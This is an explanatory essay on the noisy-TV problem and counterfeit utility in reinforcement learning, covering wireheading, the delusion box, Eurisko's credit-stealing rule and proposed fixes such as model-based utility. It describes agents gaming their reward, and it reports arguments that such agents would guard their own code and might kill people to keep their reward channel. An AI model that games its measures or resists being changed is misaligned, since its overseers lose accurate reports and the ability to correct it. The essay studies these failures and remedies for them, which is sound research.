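# The Noisy-TV Problem and the Avoidance of Counterfeit Utility

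## What counterfeit utility and curiosity rewards are

The noisy-TV problem is a failure of artificial curiosity. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. To encourage exploration, researchers often add extra reward for encountering things the program failed to predict. Random static on a television never becomes predictable, so a program trained this way can stay in front of the screen, where it keeps getting the extra reward even though there is nothing left to learn.

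An agent obtains counterfeit utility when it scores highly on its measure of success without achieving the outcome its designers wanted that measure to track. In *The basic AI drives*, Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI systems will protect their utility measurements from corruption. This would imply that capable agents avoid counterfeit utility, yet some agents trained with curiosity rewards can get stuck watching static on a screen. The two may be compatible, depending on what the agent's measure of success actually measures.

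### Utility, reward and the chess robot

An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for more desirable outcomes. The example in Omohundro (2013), *Rational agents have universal drives*, is a chess robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. Since the robot cannot be sure how a game will go, it ranks its actions by expected utility. For each action it multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, and adds up the results:

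$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Suppose each win is worth 1 and the robot can enter one of two tournaments. The first has four games with a 50% chance of winning each, for 2 expected wins. The second has ten games against stronger players with a 30% chance of winning each, for 3 expected wins, so the robot enters the second. The probabilities come from its model of the world, which is separate from the goal that determines the utilities.

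Reinforcement learning keeps most of this arithmetic but delivers the numbers differently. In the standard setup, which Murphy (2025) lays out in *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent follows a policy, a rule that turns what it has observed into an action, and a reward arrives after each action. The return is the sum of all the rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

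The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so a policy that takes the shorter route scores slightly better. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Murphy notes that this is an instance of maximising expected utility, with the sum of rewards as the utility.

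A reinforcement-learning chess robot might receive a reward of 1 for each win. If it receives the reward every time it wins and at no other time, it should play the same chess as the robot with a utility function over games. The two behave differently when the reward can be obtained some other way. In a 2008 conference talk, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagined a register inside the robot that counts its wins. If the utility function is to make the register as large as possible, the robot can run a small sub-program that increments it instead of playing chess. Doing so gains the robot nothing if its utility function refers to games won in the world.

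Wireheading is raising one's own reward signal directly instead of doing what the signal is meant to reward. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, traces the word to experiments in the 1950s by James Olds and Peter Milner, who put electrodes into the brains of rats. The rats could press a lever to stimulate the area responsible for reward, and they kept pressing it instead of eating, drinking or sleeping. Following Omohundro, Yampolskiy extends the term to counterfeit money, students who copy their assignments and companies that pay for good reviews. Calling these counterfeit utility and keeping "wireheading" for tampering with one's own signal is clearer. A forger produces banknotes, which society uses to measure the value of goods and services, without producing any goods or services, but he doesn't touch anybody's reward centre.

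### Why researchers add a bonus

A chess robot that learns only from wins gets feedback once per game, at the end, and many tasks give feedback far less often. Rewards that the task itself supplies, such as points in a video game, are called extrinsic rewards. They are sparse when almost every state and action yields zero. The learning algorithm improves a policy by comparing what earned a reward with what did not, so if every attempt earns zero, it has nothing to compare.

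Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) encountered this problem in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, in a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and got a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. With that reward alone, it did not find the goal in any trial.

One remedy is to write extra rewards by hand for steps in the right direction. This takes skilled work for every new task, and the added rewards can themselves create counterfeit utility. Murphy gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that gets an extra reward for touching the ball. The agent might learn to touch the ball, let go and touch it again indefinitely, without ever trying to win the match.

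The other remedy is a general-purpose payment for exploring. An intrinsic reward, or bonus, is a reward that the agent's own machinery computes. The agent then learns from a weighted total,

$$r_t = r^{\text{ext}}_t + \beta\, r^{\text{int}}_t$$

where β sets the exchange rate between the task and the bonus. When Burda and colleagues combined the two on a handful of sparse-reward Atari games (video games from an early home console), they weighted the extrinsic reward at 1.0 and the intrinsic at 0.01, without any tuning, and the bonus improved the score in four games out of five. In the nine-room maze, agents with a bonus typically learned to reach the goal every time.

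The simplest bonus is based on visit counts. An agent that has been in a state N times receives 1/√N, so the fourth visit earns half as much as the first. Counting works badly when the agent sees the world through a camera, because it rarely receives exactly the same image twice. A bonus for prediction error avoids this problem, because a model can learn to treat two slightly different views of a corridor as similar.

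This prediction-error bonus works as follows. Alongside its policy, the agent trains a second network, a forward model, which takes the current observation and the chosen action and predicts what the agent will observe next. The agent acts, the next observation arrives, and the machinery compares it with the prediction. The bonus is the size of the mistake:

$$r^{\text{int}}_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

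Here x_t is the observation at step t, a_t is the action and f is the forward model. The function φ turns the next observation into a list of features, which may be the raw pixels or something more compact. The forward model then trains on the observed outcome, so its error should be smaller the next time it makes the same prediction. The agent earns almost no reward in corridors it has walked many times, so the policy learns to head for unfamiliar places.

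Burda and colleagues derive the squared error from a more general quantity, the surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what it then observed. If that probability was one half, the surprisal is 1 bit. At 99% it is about 0.01 bits, and at 1% it is about 6.6 bits. When the model's predictions are bell curves of fixed width, surprisal and squared error differ only by a scaling factor and a constant. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), a paper on training predictive models, attributes the raw prediction-error reward to work that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991, before the deep networks that now compute it.

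The bonus is a stand-in for learning about the environment, and on many tasks it is a rather good one. Burda and colleagues trained agents on prediction error alone, without access to the score, and the better versions still outscored a randomly acting agent in at least 70% of the Atari games. In *Breakout*, where a ball knocks out bricks, a long run of hits leaves a complicated pattern of bricks that is hard to predict, so a curious agent scores points as a by-product. The researchers suspect that curiosity works well in games partly because designers build them to lead players from one novelty to the next. In environments that weren't designed this way, seeking novelty may not lead to progress on the task.

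### Uncertainty that data removes and uncertainty it does not

Predictions can fail because of two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more experience reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, so more experience cannot reduce it.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare asking whether a fair coin will land heads or tails with asking someone who speaks no Swahili whether the word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". A sensible person would put the odds at fifty-fifty in both cases, so either answer has a surprisal of 1 bit. Once the person learns that *kichwa* means "head", asking again yields a surprisal of zero, while every new coin toss still yields 1 bit.

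A single prediction can involve both kinds of uncertainty. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the example of a coin someone has just handed you. You do not know how the next toss will land or whether the coin is biased. After a thousand tosses you will know the bias quite precisely, but the next toss will be as random as before. A prediction-error bonus adds the two kinds of uncertainty into one number, so an agent rewarded with that number cannot tell from it whether there is anything left to learn.

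The boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest, because what counts as aleatoric depends on the model making the prediction. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that a coin toss is random only to somebody who lacks the physical details. Someone who knew the exact state of the coin as it left the thumb could predict the result with better than even odds. This matters particularly in simulated worlds, where "random" events usually come from a deterministic number generator. Burda and colleagues note that a poor learning algorithm, too small a model or a partial view of the environment can each cause the same trouble as true randomness. For a curious agent, noise is therefore anything its model will never learn to predict.

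### The noisy television

Suppose a curious agent is in a maze with a reward at the far end and a television on one wall. The agent has a remote control, and each press of the button brings up a random picture. The forward model cannot predict the picture, so the prediction error is large and so is the bonus. Elsewhere in the maze, the errors shrink as the model learns what the corridors look like, but at the television they stay large because earlier pictures don't help predict the next one. The policy that collects the most bonus is to stand in front of the screen and keep pressing the button.

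With the weight β of 0.01 from above, a discount factor of 0.99, and a television that yields an average bonus of 1 per press, the return from pressing forever is 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1. A single reward of 1 at a goal 15 steps away is worth only 0.86, so the agent does better by staying at the television, even though each press is worth only a hundredth of the goal's reward. These figures are illustrative, and a smaller bonus would reverse the result. But lowering β enough to stop the television from distracting the agent also weakens its incentive to explore everything else.

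A television that flickers on its own would raise the error for any agent watching it. The remote makes the noise a consequence of the agent's own action, which matters because some attempted cures rely on ignoring whatever the agent cannot influence. The test environments of *CIG* (2026), a paper on exploration methods, include this action-triggered noise. A designated action refreshes one region of what the agent sees, so the agent fully controls when the region changes but has no control over what appears in it.

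Burda and colleagues, who later built the maze with the television, called the thought experiment common. Murphy gives "stochastic trap" as another name for it. Many solutions have been proposed, but *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still classed robust exploration under such noise as an open problem.

The agent at the television receives a bonus that was meant to stand for learning, but it learns nothing. By the designers' standards, that is counterfeit utility. It differs from wireheading because the agent has not altered its reward signal, and the bonus is computed correctly from a real observation. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes another case, the delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations before it receives them. The agent at the television has no such device. The picture did appear, and the agent did fail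 to predict it. It is much less clear whether the utility is counterfeit by the agent's own standards, since total reward is the only measure of success it has ever had, and that total is high.

### Seeking reward and seeking a goal

Reward-seeking means acting to raise the reward signal itself, while goal-seeking means acting to bring about a state of the world. An observer usually can't tell them apart, because designers choose rewards that rise when the goal is achieved. The difference shows when an agent can raise the reward without achieving the goal, as when a chess robot can edit its own record of wins. For a curious agent in a maze, the signal is the curiosity bonus, and the obvious candidate for a goal is a better understanding of the maze. Watching the television can raise the bonus without improving that understanding.

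An agent stuck at the screen is not necessarily seeking reward. Reward can shape a policy during training without becoming the policy's goal. A policy is a rule from observations to actions, and a rule such as "when the screen is in view, press the button" need not represent reward at all. The behaviour is consistent with both reward-seeking and a habit that reward reinforced. We return to how to test this after describing the experiments and the fixes.

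Ring and Orseau use "goal-seeking agent" in a different sense from the one above. Their agent's utility is 1 at the moment it achieves its goal and 0 otherwise, but that utility depends only on the agent's observations. If the goal is to reach the top of a mountain, a convincing enough fake view from the summit gives the agent the same utility as climbing it, and they argue that the agent will use a delusion box to produce that view.

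## The argument that rational agents refuse counterfeit utility

Omohundro considers agents that can predict the consequences of their actions, including actions that change the agent itself. Such an agent could rewrite its own goal, or tamper with the part of its memory that records how well it is doing. Omohundro argues that it will normally refuse to do either, because both would leave it worse off by the standards it holds when it decides.

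### Why a rational agent protects its utility function

The argument starts from the expected utility theorem, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s and later economists extended. Omohundro (2007) summarises the theorem in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* as saying that an agent that does not act as if it were maximising expected utility can lose resources and get nothing in return. His simplest example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles, burning fuel without ending up anywhere better. Omohundro expects an AI system that can inspect and rewrite its own code to look for weaknesses like this and remove them, coming ever closer to maximising expected utility.

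The agent will also have to consider changes to its utility function, and the only standard it can judge them by is the utility function it already has. Suppose an arsonist offers to rewrite a book-loving agent so that it loves burning books. After the rewrite, the agent would be delighted with a bonfire. But it has to decide before the rewrite, when it still loves books, and it can predict that accepting will lead to fewer of them. If U is the present utility function and U′ the proposed replacement, the agent compares

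$$E[\,U \mid \text{future self pursues } U\,] \quad \text{with} \quad E[\,U \mid \text{future self pursues } U'\,]$$

The agent uses its current utility function, U, to evaluate both keeping U and replacing it. Judged by U, a future self that pursues U should do at least as well as an equally capable one that pursues something else, so the agent keeps U. It rejects even mild changes for the same reason. Omohundro thinks the chess robot would resist being made to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

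Omohundro allows three exceptions, all of which arise because an agent has to store its utility function somewhere physical. An agent whose utility is the total time its stored utility function is zero would do best to overwrite the function with zero. An agent that is short of memory might delete a part of the function it never expects to use. An agent in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge even when revenge would harm it, and show this to its opponent as a deterrent. He thinks designers are unlikely to build the first kind of agent or to run into the second case.

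*AI prediction case study 5* objects that the general claim about AI systems needs more assumptions than Omohundro states. It offers humans as possible counterexamples, since they aren't expected utility maximisers and don't often try to become more rational. Omohundro answers that people can't rewrite themselves, and that evolution only repairs weaknesses that some competitor is already exploiting. That explains the human case, but the theorem still shows only that irrationality could leave an agent worse off in some possible situation. It doesn't show that a given system would ever find the irrationality worth fixing, and Omohundro himself says that the repair must not take too many resources.

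### The chess robot and its counter

Faking the measure is a different kind of tampering, because the agent can do it without changing its utility function. The chess robot could install the sub-program that adds to its register of wins. In the passage of *The basic AI drives* that Yampolskiy quotes, Omohundro has the robot test the idea in its model of the world, which includes a model of itself. The robot sees that a version of itself with the new sub-program wins no additional games. It would win fewer, since it would spend its time incrementing the counter.

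Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 games if it leaves the register alone. If it installs the sub-program, it will win none, and the register will reach a billion.

| Action | Score if utility is games won | Score if utility is the number in the register |
|---|---|---|
| Play chess | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Run the sub-program | 0 | 1,000,000,000 |

A robot with either utility function can be perfectly rational and understand exactly what the sub-program does, but a robot with the first function refuses to run it, while a robot with the second runs it at once.

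Omohundro uses the same distinction to explain why people are vulnerable to drugs. In *The basic AI drives* he imagines that the chess machine had evolved, without access to its own internals. Its utility function might then have been "maximise the value of this counter", with the counter wired to a sensor that detects wins. The machine would play good chess while that was the only way to move the counter. Once it could access its internals, it would correctly conclude that it could do much better by incrementing the counter directly. Omohundro thinks human pleasure works like that counter, as a signal for the things we want. He concludes that an agent able to modify itself needs self-knowledge and a representation of its real goal, or it will be open to this kind of corruption.

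So the argument covers only some rational agents. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* makes the same distinction, setting aside reinforcement-learning agents, which may hijack their own reward, and discussing systems whose utility function assigns value to states of affairs. An agent that actually maximises a prediction-error bonus belongs with the vulnerable agents. Its score is the size of an error it computes internally, so Omohundro's reasoning gives it no reason to stop watching a noisy television.

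### Counterfeiting among people and inside Eurisko

Omohundro's human examples mostly involve an arms race between people who rely on a measure and people who fake it. Governments make banknotes harder to copy and employ the Secret Service to catch forgers, and forgers respond with better techniques. Online shoppers learn to ignore reviewers with only a few reviews, which makes reviewers with long records more credible and therefore more worth bribing. Fake designer handbags take sales from the originals and make them worse signals of wealth. When schools tied teachers' pay to test scores, some teachers joined in the cheating.

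These cases don't quite match the chess robot. The forger does well by his own standards, and the people he harms are the ones who rely on the money. The cases show that people tend to tamper with a measure when they gain from a high reading, but not that an agent would fake a measure of something it wants for its own sake. The closest human case of that is addiction.

Another case comes from Eurisko, a discovery program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. It worked in areas such as number theory, chip design and a naval war game, using rules of thumb that it could also revise. In *EURISKO*, Lenat dates the idea to 1976 and describes how the program attached a numerical "Worth" to its concepts. It also rated its rules by how often they had contributed to something valuable. According to Omohundro, a rule emerged whose only action was to search for highly rated rules and add its own name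 to the list of rules that had proposed them. This rule earned a very high rating because it seemed to deserve part of the credit for everything good that happened in the system.

Yampolskiy also quotes Lenat on a second episode. Lenat would leave Eurisko running overnight and often find it "dead" in the morning. The program had changed its rules of judgment so that making no errors counted as much as making productive discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing for the rest of the night. Lenat responded by putting the code that judged success where Eurisko could not modify it. He also let the program rewrite its own control code, which he reports always caused bugs.

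Neither episode contradicts Omohundro's argument, because Eurisko had no model in which it could check whether a change would lead to more discoveries. But the parasitic rule does raise a problem that the example of the single-minded chess robot doesn't show, since the fake credit benefited one component at the expense of the whole. A large system may have a sound overall goal and still contain parts that gain by exploiting the way it assigns credit. Omohundro expects advanced systems to need something like an internal police force or immune system against this, though he admits that it isn't yet clear what form the protection would take.

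### Yampolskiy's dissent

When Yampolskiy surveyed the problem, he described a consensus that sufficiently advanced machines would choose not to wirehead. Among the arguments he quotes is Eliezer Yudkowsky's story about Gandhi and a pill that makes people want to kill. Gandhi refuses the pill because he does not want to kill anyone and knows that he probably would if he took it. Yampolskiy replies that the story assumes Gandhi knows exactly what the pill does. Someone who found a pill in real life would have to work out its effects and could get them wrong.

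He gives the example of an agent that correctly judges the consequences of changing its own reward function 99% of the time, which would be far better than any human. It would still get one decision in a hundred wrong, so a machine that makes trillions of decisions a second would go astray as soon as someone turned it on. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting through just 100 such decisions without a mistake is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%.

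The calculation treats every decision as one about self-modification, but an agent might face very few of those. An agent that knows its error rate can also allow for it. Suppose a modification brings a gain of 1 if the agent has judged it correctly and a loss of 1,000 if it has not. With a 1% chance of error, the expected result is a loss of about 9, so a rational agent would not make the modification. Yampolskiy's objection is stronger against an agent that has to modify itself often or has no good estimate of how often it is wrong.

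His other objection is that an agent that fully understands its own design may notice that its overall aim is to fulfil goals in general. It could then swap its present goal for an easier one. This only works if the agent wants a high score from whatever utility function it has, which makes it close to the robot that wants a large number in its register. The chess robot's utility function counts only games won, so a future self that has an easier goal and plays no chess scores zero.

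Yampolskiy also asks why some people wirehead. He argues that people have no explicit reward function and pick up their goals more or less arbitrarily, so those without a strong commitment have little to lose. Tomasik (2014) suggests that an agent, whether machine or organism, may avoid faking its reward because it is too limited to know how, or because it is clever enough to see that faking would serve its present values badly. He calls the argument speculative and says that experience with real AI systems may prove it wrong. Even if he is right, some agents could be capable enough to find the shortcut but have no goal that would make them reject it.

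### The delusion box and four kinds of agent

Ring and Orseau give four such agents access to the shortcut and work out which would take it. Everything the world sends to the agent first passes through the delusion box. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box to run. The box initially passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can replace its program with one that produces any output the agent chooses.

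The agents are idealised variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect learner. AIXI considers every computable world consistent with its experience, and no real computer could run it. Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent has explored enough to be sufficiently confident that the box exists. The four agents differ only in their utility functions and in how much weight they give to different future steps.

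| Agent | Utility at each step | Weight on the future | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward it observes, from 0 to 1 | Equal up to a fixed horizon | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations meet the goal, at most once | Halves with every step | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicts its next observation correctly | Equal up to a fixed horizon | Yes |
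| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the prior probability of everything it has observed | All on one distant step | Not consistently |

The case of the reinforcement-learning agent is the simplest, because its reward is part of what it observes. It can program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and let r be the average reward it would earn honestly. If it tries to use the box, it expects at least P. If it behaves honestly, it expects at most P·r + (1 − P), which generously assumes that it would earn the full reward of 1 in any world without a box. Using the box is therefore better when

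$$P > P r + (1 - P), \quad \text{that is, when} \quad P > \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

If the agent earns 0.5 on average by honest work, it will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. If it earns 0.9, the threshold rises to about 91%. Because the calculation strongly favors honest work, the agent may well switch at a lower level of confidence. Only an agent that already earns the maximum reward honestly has no reason to switch, however sure it is.

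Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent gets its single point of utility when its observations show that it has achieved the goal, and the point loses half its value with every step that passes. Say the shortest sequence of faked observations that would satisfy the goal has length 2, and the honest route takes 7 steps. The honest route is worth 2⁻⁷, or about 0.008. The fake is worth 2⁻² = 0.25 if the box works, so the agent multiplies that by P. It uses the box when

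$$P > 2^{\,2-7} = \tfrac{1}{32} \approx 0.03$$

With these numbers, a 3% suspicion that the box exists is nearly enough to make cheating worthwhile. The threshold depends only on how many steps the fake saves. If it saves one step, the agent has to be more than 50% sure that the box exists, and if it saves none, the agent gains nothing by cheating.

The prediction-seeking agent tries to predict what it will see next. It makes errors while learning which world it is in, and more complex worlds lead to more errors. If it initially gave its world a probability of about one in a thousand, it makes roughly ten errors. It makes fewer errors learning that the world contains a box than learning everything else about that world. Once it knows about the box, it programs the box to output something perfectly predictable, which blocks out the real observations that could have surprised it.

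The knowledge-seeking agent has nearly the opposite goal. It does best when it observes things it considered improbable, because these rule out the largest share of the worlds it still thinks possible. The box doesn't help with this, because the agent wrote the box's program, so the output can't distinguish one world that contains a box from another. Only observations of the real world beyond the box can do that. The argument treats each candidate world as a deterministic program, an assumption that becomes important once the world or the box is random. Strictly, it also covers only an optimal version of the agent that already knows its environment, and Ring and Orseau only expect the learning version to behave similarly.

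They describe their results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs, so these thresholds are less certain than the formulas may make them seem. But the case against the reinforcement-learning agent requires only that the agent can control the channel that delivers its reward, and that it cares only about reward.

An agent that has found the box may still be harmful. Ring and Orseau also consider a world that can overwrite the agent's code. There, a reinforcement-learning agent with a box gets full reward as long as it exists in its current form, so the only threat to its reward is being changed. They argue that, in a simplified case, its best strategy is to behave exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code. Yampolskiy lists, as a possible consequence, a machine killing people to keep control of its reward channel.

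### Goals about observations and goals about the world

Omohundro argued that agents with goals won't counterfeit utility, but Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent does. The disagreement arises because this agent's goal refers only to its observations, as in the example of the faked view from a summit. The agent can tell that the box produces a fake, but its utility function has no term for whether the observations are genuine.

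Omohundro's chess robot judges actions by how many games its model of the world predicts it will win. The model predicts that using the box would produce a convincing picture of checkmate but no additional wins, so the robot refuses for the same reason that it refuses to tamper with its register.

Neither agent changes its utility function. The goal-seeking agent in the delusion box still has its original goal and is achieving it as quickly as it can, so safeguards on the utility function don't help here. For example, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful by its present utility function. Ring and Orseau point out that this requirement would not stop an agent from using the box.

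But an agent never has direct access to the world, so it has to calculate utility from its experience. Dewey, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, suggests that an agent's history can contain the evidence it needs. If the agent has tampered with a sensor, its history will include the tampering, and a well-designed utility function will stop relying on that sensor. This requires a utility function that takes into account the agent's actions as well as its observations, unlike the one used by Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent.

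### Computing utility from a model of the world

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) turned this idea into a procedure. The agent first infers a model of the world from its whole history of actions and observations, then calculates utility from what the model implies about the world. Hibbard uses his dogs as an example. He is content because he believes they are resting in the kitchen, though he can't see or hear them. His satisfaction depends on his beliefs about the dogs, so a device that showed him pictures of happy dogs would not satisfy him. He also notes that watching a film on television doesn't confuse him, because it updates his ideas about a make-believe world but not his model of the real one.

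Formally, the agent picks the program q that best explains its history h, with a preference for shorter programs. The model usually leaves some uncertainty about the hidden state of the world, so the agent averages over the possibilities z:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z)$$

One of Hibbard's two test worlds shows why this agent leaves its sensors alone. The world contains a single bit, which stays the same for four steps and then takes a new random value. The agent sees the bit through a sensor that it can overwrite, and it scores 1 whenever its previous action matched the bit's real value. An agent that keeps watching can predict the bit on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, so it averages (3 × 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. If it overwrites its sensor, it can no longer see the bit's real value, and its average falls to 0.5. An agent that scored itself on matching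 the *observed* bit could set the sensor to agree with its action and get 1 every time.

The model-based agent needs accurate information about the world to score well, and the box would cut it off from that information. Hibbard acknowledges that this reason disappears in a fully deterministic world once the agent has a perfect model of it, because the agent can then predict everything without observing. He also says that his two examples do not amount to a proof for any broad class of agents.

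Hibbard proves that an agent will never change its utility function if it modifies itself only when the change is a strict improvement, discounts the future at a constant rate, and runs a program that the world can't read or overwrite. This supports Omohundro's claim that agents preserve their utility functions. But the proof holds for any utility function, so a reinforcement-learning agent that meets these conditions would also keep the one that makes it use the delusion box.

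Two practical difficulties remain. The designers write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they have to describe what they care about in a way that the agent can later match to something in the model. In Hibbard's example, utility is 1 when a man called John Smith is healthy. If nothing in the learned model corresponds to John Smith or his health, the agent fails or has to keep searching. The agent also needs an initial training period, during which a separate utility function motivates it to explore. If the designers used a prediction-error bonus for this, the agent could spend the whole period watching a noisy television and never start pursuing its proper goal.

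The approach also relies on the model being accurate. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, answers that an agent with a bad model has much simpler problems than wireheading. He gives the example of mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting himself while drying his hair. That's true, but not all modelling errors are random accidents. An agent that compares thousands of possible actions and picks the one with the highest predicted utility is more likely to pick an action whose value its model overestimates, so it can end up with counterfeit utility without seeking it.

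### Learning the utility function from reward

Writing down a utility function over states of the world is difficult if the goal is something like making people happy, and harder still if the agent's model is a neural network whose internal states nobody can read. A reward signal is much easier to provide, but it can lead to wireheading. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, try to combine the advantages of both. Their agent treats reward as evidence about a true utility function that it does not know. It starts with a probability for each of a range of candidate utility functions and updates these probabilities using the rewards it receives.

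This is not enough by itself, because the agent can tamper with the evidence about what its designers want. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a chess agent that considers two possible utility functions. The first, with probability 2/3, gives −1 for losing, and the second, with probability 1/3, gives +1. Both give 0 for a neutral position. If the agent deliberately loses and rigs its sensor to report a reward of 1, it will conclude that the second function is certainly the true one, because only that function gives 1 for a loss. It will then value the loss at 1, which is better than the 0 from a neutral position.

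The repair is a restriction on which actions the agent may choose. For every state that an action might lead to, the agent compares two probabilities for each possible reward:

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

B is the probability that the sensor will report reward r in state s. C is the probability, under the agent's current beliefs, that the true utility of s is r. An action is permissible only if B and C are equal. In the chess example, a rigged sensor is certain to report 1 after a loss, but the agent assigns a probability of only 1/3 to a loss having a true utility of 1, so it may not rig the sensor. If it loses with a working sensor, the expected utility is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is worse than the neutral position.

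Everitt and Hutter prove that, under this restriction, the observed reward doesn't enter the agent's calculation when it chooses an action. The agent ranks its actions by the expected utility of the states they lead to, averaged over its current beliefs about the true utility function. It can still learn from reward. They compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to open the fridge shouldn't change your mind about whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. Rigging the sensor would be like holding a photograph of milk in front of your eyes as you open the door.

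They also tested the idea in a small simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor settings. One setting reported rewards accurately, one reversed their sign, one always reported the worst reward, and one always reported the best. The ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always chose a state with the sensor stuck on the best reward. In most versions of the simulation, the restricted agent could choose only states with an accurate sensor. The experiment confirms that the mathematics works as intended when the agent can go directly to any state, but it provides little evidence about more complicated environments.

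Omohundro's chess robot does not want to fake its wins, whereas Everitt and Hutter's agent would fake its evidence if it could, as the unrestricted version does. The designers prevent this by removing the option. The restriction removes only the incentive for tampering. In the neutral chess position, the agent expects a reward of 0 under either utility function, so a sensor stuck at 0 would pass the test. Everitt and Hutter think this sort of delusion is unlikely to happen by accident.

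Everitt and Hutter prove their result for an agent that takes a single action and receives a single reward, and they leave longer sequences for future work. In longer sequences, Omohundro's point about protecting a utility function becomes a problem. An agent that always maximises utility according to its current best guess about the true function can foresee that further evidence may change its guess and lead its future self to pursue something else. That would be a loss by its present standards, so it has a reason to avoid learning, and in the extreme case to remove its own ability to learn. Everitt and Hutter designed their agent to value outcomes by what it will believe after seeing the reward, so that it has no such reason to stop learning.

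## Why prediction error pays for noise and information gain does not

Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent resists the delusion box, but it seeks improbable observations, much like an agent with a prediction-error bonus. It could therefore get stuck in front of a noisy television, depending on how its utility function separates learning from surprise.

### The surprise that is left when there is nothing to learn

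Suppose an agent's model of the world is perfect, so that it gives every outcome its true probability. The agent will still be surprised whenever the world is random. Its average surprisal is

$$E[-\log_2 p(o)] = \sum_o p(o)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(o)} = H(p)$$

where p(o) is the probability of outcome o. The quantity H is the entropy of the outcome, the standard measure of how unpredictable it is. A corridor that always leads to the same room has an entropy of 0 bits. A door that opens nine times out of ten has 0.47 bits, and a fair coin has 1. A television that picks one of 1,024 pictures at random, all equally likely, has 10.

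The agent has nothing to learn from any of these. But if it maximises surprisal, it will prefer the television to the coin, the coin to the door and the door to the corridor. Further experience can't change this order, because the model is already correct.

When the model is wrong, surprisal has a second component. If the model gives the outcomes probabilities q and the true probabilities are p, the average surprisal is

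$$E[-\log_2 q(o)] = H(p) + D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The last term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It measures the average extra surprisal, in bits, that results from believing q when the truth is p, and it is zero only when p and q are equal. An agent that thinks the unreliable door opens half the time has an average surprisal of 1 bit. Of this, 0.47 bits come from the door's randomness and 0.53 from the agent's mistaken belief, and training removes only the 0.53.

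A designer who wants the agent to learn would like to reward only the second part. The agent can't calculate that part directly without knowing the true probabilities, but it does have its own uncertainty about them.

### Subtracting the randomness

A Bayesian agent keeps a list of hypotheses about how the world works and gives each a probability, or weight, which it revises after every observation. Let w(m) be the weight of hypothesis m, and p(o | m) the probability that m gives to outcome o. The agent's own prediction is the weighted average:

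$$\bar p(o) = \sum_m w(m)\, p(o \mid m)$$

The entropy of this prediction covers both kinds of uncertainty, since the agent may be unsure which hypothesis is true and each hypothesis may itself involve chance. Now imagine that somebody told the agent which hypothesis was true. The uncertainty that remained would be the entropy under that hypothesis. The agent doesn't know which one it would be told, so it averages over all of them. The difference is the information gain:

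$$IG = H(\bar p) - \sum_m w(m)\, H\big(p(\cdot \mid m)\big)$$

The subtracted sum is the aleatoric part, and what is left is epistemic.

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have heads on both sides. The agent expects heads with probability 0.75, and the entropy of that prediction is 0.81 bits. If the agent knew the coin was fair, it would still have 1 bit of uncertainty about the toss, and if it knew the coin had two heads, it would have none, so the average is 0.5 bits. The information gain of the next toss is the difference, 0.31 bits.

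There is a second way to get the same number, which is to look at how much each possible result would change the agent's beliefs. The Bayesian surprise of an observation is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old:

$$S(o) = \sum_m w(m \mid o)\, \log_2 \frac{w(m \mid o)}{w(m)}$$

If the coin lands tails, it must be fair. The weight of that hypothesis rises from one half to 1, and the Bayesian surprise is 1 bit. If it lands heads, the weight of that hypothesis falls only slightly, to one third, and the surprise is 0.08 bits. Tails has a probability of 0.25, so the average surprise is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.08, which is again 0.31 bits.

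This follows from Bayes' rule, by which the ratio of the new weight to the old equals p(o | m) divided by the agent's own prediction for o. Substituting that ratio and averaging over outcomes turns the second formula into the first. Information gain is therefore the Bayesian surprise the agent expects before it acts.

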